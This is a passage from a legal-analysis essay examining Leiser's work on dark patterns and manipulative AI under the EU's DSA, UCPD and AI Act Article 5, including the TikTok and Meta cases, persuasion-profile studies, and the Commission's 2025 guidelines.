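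Leiser and Santos partly foresaw this. In 2024 they noted that the DSA's recitals mention interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and that Article 35 lets the Commission demand changes to a service's design. The cases suggest that they were right to look beyond Article 25, and that the DSA as a whole covers more of a service's architecture than that article's wording implies. The Commission also examined internal data and documents from both companies, the kind of information that Leiser and Santos consider necessary for finding the most deeply hidden patterns.

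However, the cases do not show that either company used a darkest pattern. Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that a platform handled a serious risk badly, not that it manipulated anyone into a choice they would not otherwise have made. A feed that keeps offering sad videos to someone who watches them may be harmful without being deceptive. Articles 34 and 35 also do not cover smaller services, however manipulative their algorithms are.

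All the findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms its views, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok has called the February findings "categorically false". Julian Morgan notes in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the X case took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, decisions on addictive design would come in 2027 or later, with appeals to follow.

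Morgan also doubts that the findings would survive in court. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and he argues that a company could not have foreseen from their text that it had to switch these features off. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first. His objection is strongest for adult users, because the Commission did publish guidelines on minors in July 2025, under Article 28. Under those guidelines, platforms should not expose children to endless scrolling or videos that start automatically.

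### The report on minors

*Deceptive Design and Minors*, Leiser's report in the Dutch parliamentary record, is also about children. Its summary does not name a commissioning body, and its inclusion in the record does not prove that a ministry or parliament ordered it.

In the report, Leiser argues that the GDPR and the DSA rely too much on transparency and consent, which work poorly for children. A twelve-year-old who reads that an app personalises its feed is unlikely to work out how this will affect their evenings. He also identifies a gap in consumer law, which does not consistently treat children as consumers in the digital spaces where they spend much of their time, so the UCPD may not protect them there.

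Besides the audits and design standards for children, he recommends banning dynamic pricing, personalised urgency cues and nudges that exploit cognitive biases and encourage addictive behaviour. He wants the same protection for minors across the EU, and suggests learning from South Korea and Australia. He also warns about "Large Action Models", AI systems that predict what users want and act on the prediction, for instance by prompting a child to make a small purchase at an emotional moment.

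In the report, Leiser states as a fact that platforms use AI-driven designs to exploit children's vulnerabilities, but in the 2024 study he and Santos had found no substantial evidence that personalised dark patterns were common. Regular audits could help to establish how common they are, but his recommendation, as worded, asks platforms to audit their own algorithms. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks, and the Commission's complaint against TikTok and Meta is that they did this badly. Outside auditors with access to the same internal data would be more likely to find what a platform would prefer not to report.

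## How Leiser reads the AI Act's ban on manipulation

Leiser thinks the AI Act could cover manipulation that Article 25 of the DSA misses, because the Act regulates AI systems and not only the screens people see. He argued this in a 2024 article on "psychological patterns", designs that exploit users' psychology to lead them into decisions they did not intend. He wrote the article before the Act became law, using a leaked draft of the final agreement. The draft's ban on manipulation is almost identical to the enacted one, but parts of his analysis still follow the Commission's original proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques (those that influence people without their noticing).

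### Five kinds of manipulation

Leiser sorts twenty techniques into five categories. Sensory manipulation works through sound, colour and other stimuli, such as background audio that changes a shopper's mood. Algorithmic manipulation adapts the service to each user's behaviour. For example, a site might respond slowly whenever a user tries to opt out of tracking, until they give up. Behavioural conditioning uses rewards, penalties and feedback to form habits, as when an app detects that someone responds well to rewards and times them to bring that person back.

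System dependency and control covers ways of tying people to a service. A company might present an update as an improvement when it steers users towards the choices the company prefers. Structural manipulation comes from the way a service distributes power and information. In one of Leiser's examples, a platform restricts some users' access to data or features to pressure them to pay.

Half the techniques appear in two of the categories. Some are not obviously manipulative. Leiser includes network effects, but a messaging service becomes more useful as a person's friends join, which can keep people there without anyone deceiving them. Many of the techniques also do not need AI. A programmer could slow down an opt-out page with one fixed rule, and Article 5 would not apply because it covers only AI systems.

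### The snacking experiment

Leiser's main experimental evidence concerns persuasion profiles, which record the methods of influence that work best on a particular person. One person might respond to expert advice and another to what their friends are doing. In *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), Kaptein, de Ruyter and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure these differences and validated it with 215 people.

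They then ran a two-week trial in which 73 people received text messages encouraging them to snack less. Some messages used a method of persuasion that matched the recipient's questionnaire scores, some used a random method, and others deliberately used one that did not suit the recipient. According to *Adaptive persuasive systems*, the matched messages reduced snacking more than either alternative.

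Leiser calls the result a "testament to the potency" of design based on psychological profiles, but it is weak evidence about commercial AI. The participants were in a programme to reduce snacking, so the messages pushed them towards the programme's own goal. Participants also reported their own snacking. The profiles came from a questionnaire, whereas a company would usually have to infer them from customers' behaviour. Two weeks is also too short to show a lasting change.

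Kaptein and van Halteren later tested the method in a setting closer to business, using persuasion profiles to tailor email reminders in a field trial with 1,129 people (*Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*). A randomised trial in health promotion, *Evaluation of computer-tailored motivational messaging in a health promotion context* (2019), found that tailoring improved people's attitudes to the messages but did not necessarily change their behaviour in the longer term.

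A company with millions of customers could still profit from a small, short-lived effect. But these trials promoted healthier habits or continued use of a service. They were not designed to test whether tailored persuasion can seriously harm people, and Article 5 requires evidence of that harm.

### Six conditions and an inaudible sound

Leiser breaks Article 5(1)(a) into six conditions, and a practice is banned only if it meets all of them. He gives an example of sensory manipulation in which an AI system detects that a user is bored and plays an imperceptible sound to keep them engaged. He does not test the example against each condition, but doing so shows where a case would be hardest to prove.

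| Condition | The boredom sound |
|---|---|
| Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Easy to show if the app is available in the EU |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The sound qualifies as subliminal if it can influence people at all |
| The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | The aim of prolonging use helps, but the intended or actual change must be substantial |
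| The distortion appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Users cannot allow for a sound they do not know about |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | A comparison of users with and without the sound could show this |
| The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Staying in an app for longer is not harmful in itself |

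The European Commission lists sounds too quiet for people to hear as an example of a subliminal technique in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique and the change in behaviour, judged partly by existing scientific knowledge. The only experiment Leiser describes in his article used text messages that people could read, so it does not show that an inaudible sound would work.

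The company might have the missing evidence. Suppose it played the sound to a random half of its users, and they stayed an average of twelve minutes longer than the others. Its records would then show the sound's purpose and effect.

The investigator would still have to prove significant harm, and twelve more minutes in a game would not be enough. If a user played until three in the morning for months and became ill from lack of sleep, the harm would be serious. But the investigator would have to connect the illness to the sound, and the company could blame the game's popularity or the user's problems at home.

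The European Commission makes this step somewhat easier by accepting harm that is reasonably likely but has not yet happened. It also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each person must be significant. If a million users each lost twelve minutes, they would lose almost 23 years in total, but the sound would probably still be lawful under Article 5.

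Leiser expects a causal link to be "arduous" to demonstrate. His main concern is autonomy, which people can lose without suffering any other harm. The Commission, by contrast, considers that the ban does not cover, for example, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

### People in vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. As in Article 5(1)(a), the system must materially distort behaviour, or aim to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But an investigator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

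A case about the boredom sound would therefore be easier if the system exploited children's vulnerabilities. The European Commission accepts that a level of harm tolerable for adults may be significant for a child. One of its examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives out unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely. But the Commission says Article 5(1)(a) may cover systems that exploit it.

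### Leiser's proposed reading

Leiser wants courts to interpret both bans more broadly, and he drafts wording for them to follow. His version of Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that substantially alter behaviour by influencing people "at a subconscious level" and that are likely to cause, or could cause, physical or psychological harm. The harm would no longer have to be significant.

This would make it much easier to make a case against the boredom sound, since lost sleep is a potential harm. But it would also make the ban very wide, because a music app that quietly learns what keeps people listening could make someone lose a night's sleep. Leiser still requires a substantial change in behaviour, which would exclude some harmless products, but a very successful one would probably still be covered.

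In other ways, his wording is narrower than the enacted text, since it leaves out the separate references to purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. Suppose a chatbot imitates the voice of a woman's son and persuades her to send it her savings. She hears every word, so the influence is not subconscious in the ordinary sense, and her main loss is financial, a harm his wording does not mention. The enacted ban covers deception, and the Commission counts financial loss as harm. Leiser separately recommends defining manipulative and deceptive techniques, so he probably did not mean to exclude them.

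Leiser's version of Article 5(1)(b) would protect people whose suggestibility, cognitive biases or other psychological characteristics make them easier to manipulate. That could extend a special rule for vulnerable groups to nearly everyone because, as he argued in his early work, cognitive biases are a normal part of how people think.

He also reads this second ban as covering only systems "purposefully designed" to exploit such vulnerabilities, a limit the enacted text doesn't contain. That limit could exclude a model that learns by itself to pressure hesitant customers, the kind of hidden pattern that worried him and Santos.

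A court is unlikely to adopt his version as a whole. Judges can interpret "subliminal" or "harm" generously in light of the Act's purpose, but they cannot ignore the word "significant". They also cannot easily add psychological traits to Article 5(1)(b). The European Parliament had proposed protecting people's known or predicted personality traits, but the legislators left them out of the final text, and a judge who added them would be reversing that choice.

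The penalties also make a court less likely to extend the ban beyond its text. According to Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, so the law must make clear to companies what it forbids. Leiser's wording would work better as a proposal to amend the Act.

### What the Commission has clarified

Other researchers had already criticised the draft ban as unclear, including Franklin and colleagues in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), which Leiser cites. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed definitions for the Act's main terms on manipulation. Its definition of personality traits drew on psychology's "Big Five" model, which includes agreeableness and neuroticism, and it noted that social media posts and browser histories can reveal these traits. Leiser's list of techniques therefore adds more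 to the debate than his call for a definition of personality traits, which was not new.

In its guidelines, the European Commission answers several of Leiser's questions, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Leiser worried that "beyond consciousness" might cover only stimuli that people cannot perceive, which would leave out visible advertisements targeted with biometric data. The Commission reads the phrase more broadly. It says a technique can be subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions, so a visible advertisement could qualify.

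Leiser also writes at one point that the ban covers only subliminal manipulation, even though his own list of conditions includes manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives to subliminal ones. The Commission confirms that they are alternatives. It gives the example of manipulation by a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The ban would still apply to that system only if significant harm was reasonably likely.

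The Commission says the word "purposefully" does not require a person who intends to manipulate, and that the ban can apply to a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data. This matters for the hidden patterns Leiser describes, since a company could otherwise avoid the ban by saying that nobody had programmed the behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes an exception for incidental manipulation where the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm.

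The European Commission interprets "informed decision" better than Leiser does. He wants the term to mean a decision made with "a complete understanding of all relevant information, outcomes, and alternatives". Hardly anyone decides anything that way, and in his early work he criticised regulators for expecting people to. The Commission asks for an understanding of the relevant information, including the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on the person's behaviour. That standard is still demanding, but a regulator could apply it.

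Leiser also wanted the law to address AI that changes people's preferences over time. The Commission includes influence on how people form values and opinions, which covers some of this. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that criterion is highly subjective and may be hard to apply.

The Commission is less clear about what counts as significant harm. It confirms that harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and lists factors such as severity, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. But it sets no fixed threshold and calls for a case-by-case assessment. It also acknowledges that psychological harm is harder to measure, which matters for the boredom sound and many of Leiser's other examples.

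Leiser's work may have influenced the Commission's guidelines. In a table of techniques and harms, he describes "temporal manipulation" as altering users' perception of time and causing "impatience or dependence". The guidelines use the same term for the same technique and list its effects as "impatience and dependence". They do not cite him there, so the similarity suggests, but does not prove, that the Commission used his article.

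### Consumer law and enforcement

The UCPD is likely to be more useful than the AI Act against manipulation that leads people to buy things. As the European Commission notes, the UCPD does not require significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken. If the boredom sound kept customers in a shopping app until they bought something, it could meet that test.

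The AI Act adds more to existing law outside commercial dealings, where the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) does not apply. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views and violence. Consumer law would be poorly suited to that case, and the harm could clearly be significant.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5, and that responsibility for enforcing it was spread across many national bodies. At that point, there were no decisions against which to test Leiser's interpretation of the bans, whereas there had been for his work on dark patterns.

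Leiser has continued both lines of work in a 2025 book on dark patterns and a 2026 book on AI and neurodata (data recorded from the brain and nervous system). The cover praise includes an endorsement from his co-author Santos, so it can't replace independent reviews.

Neurodata may also produce clearer cases under Article 5. The European Commission describes a game players control with headgear that detects brain activity. Without the players' knowledge, AI trains their brains to reveal private information, such as bank details. If someone used those details to empty a player's account, the harm would be much easier to prove than the harm from spending a few extra minutes in an app.
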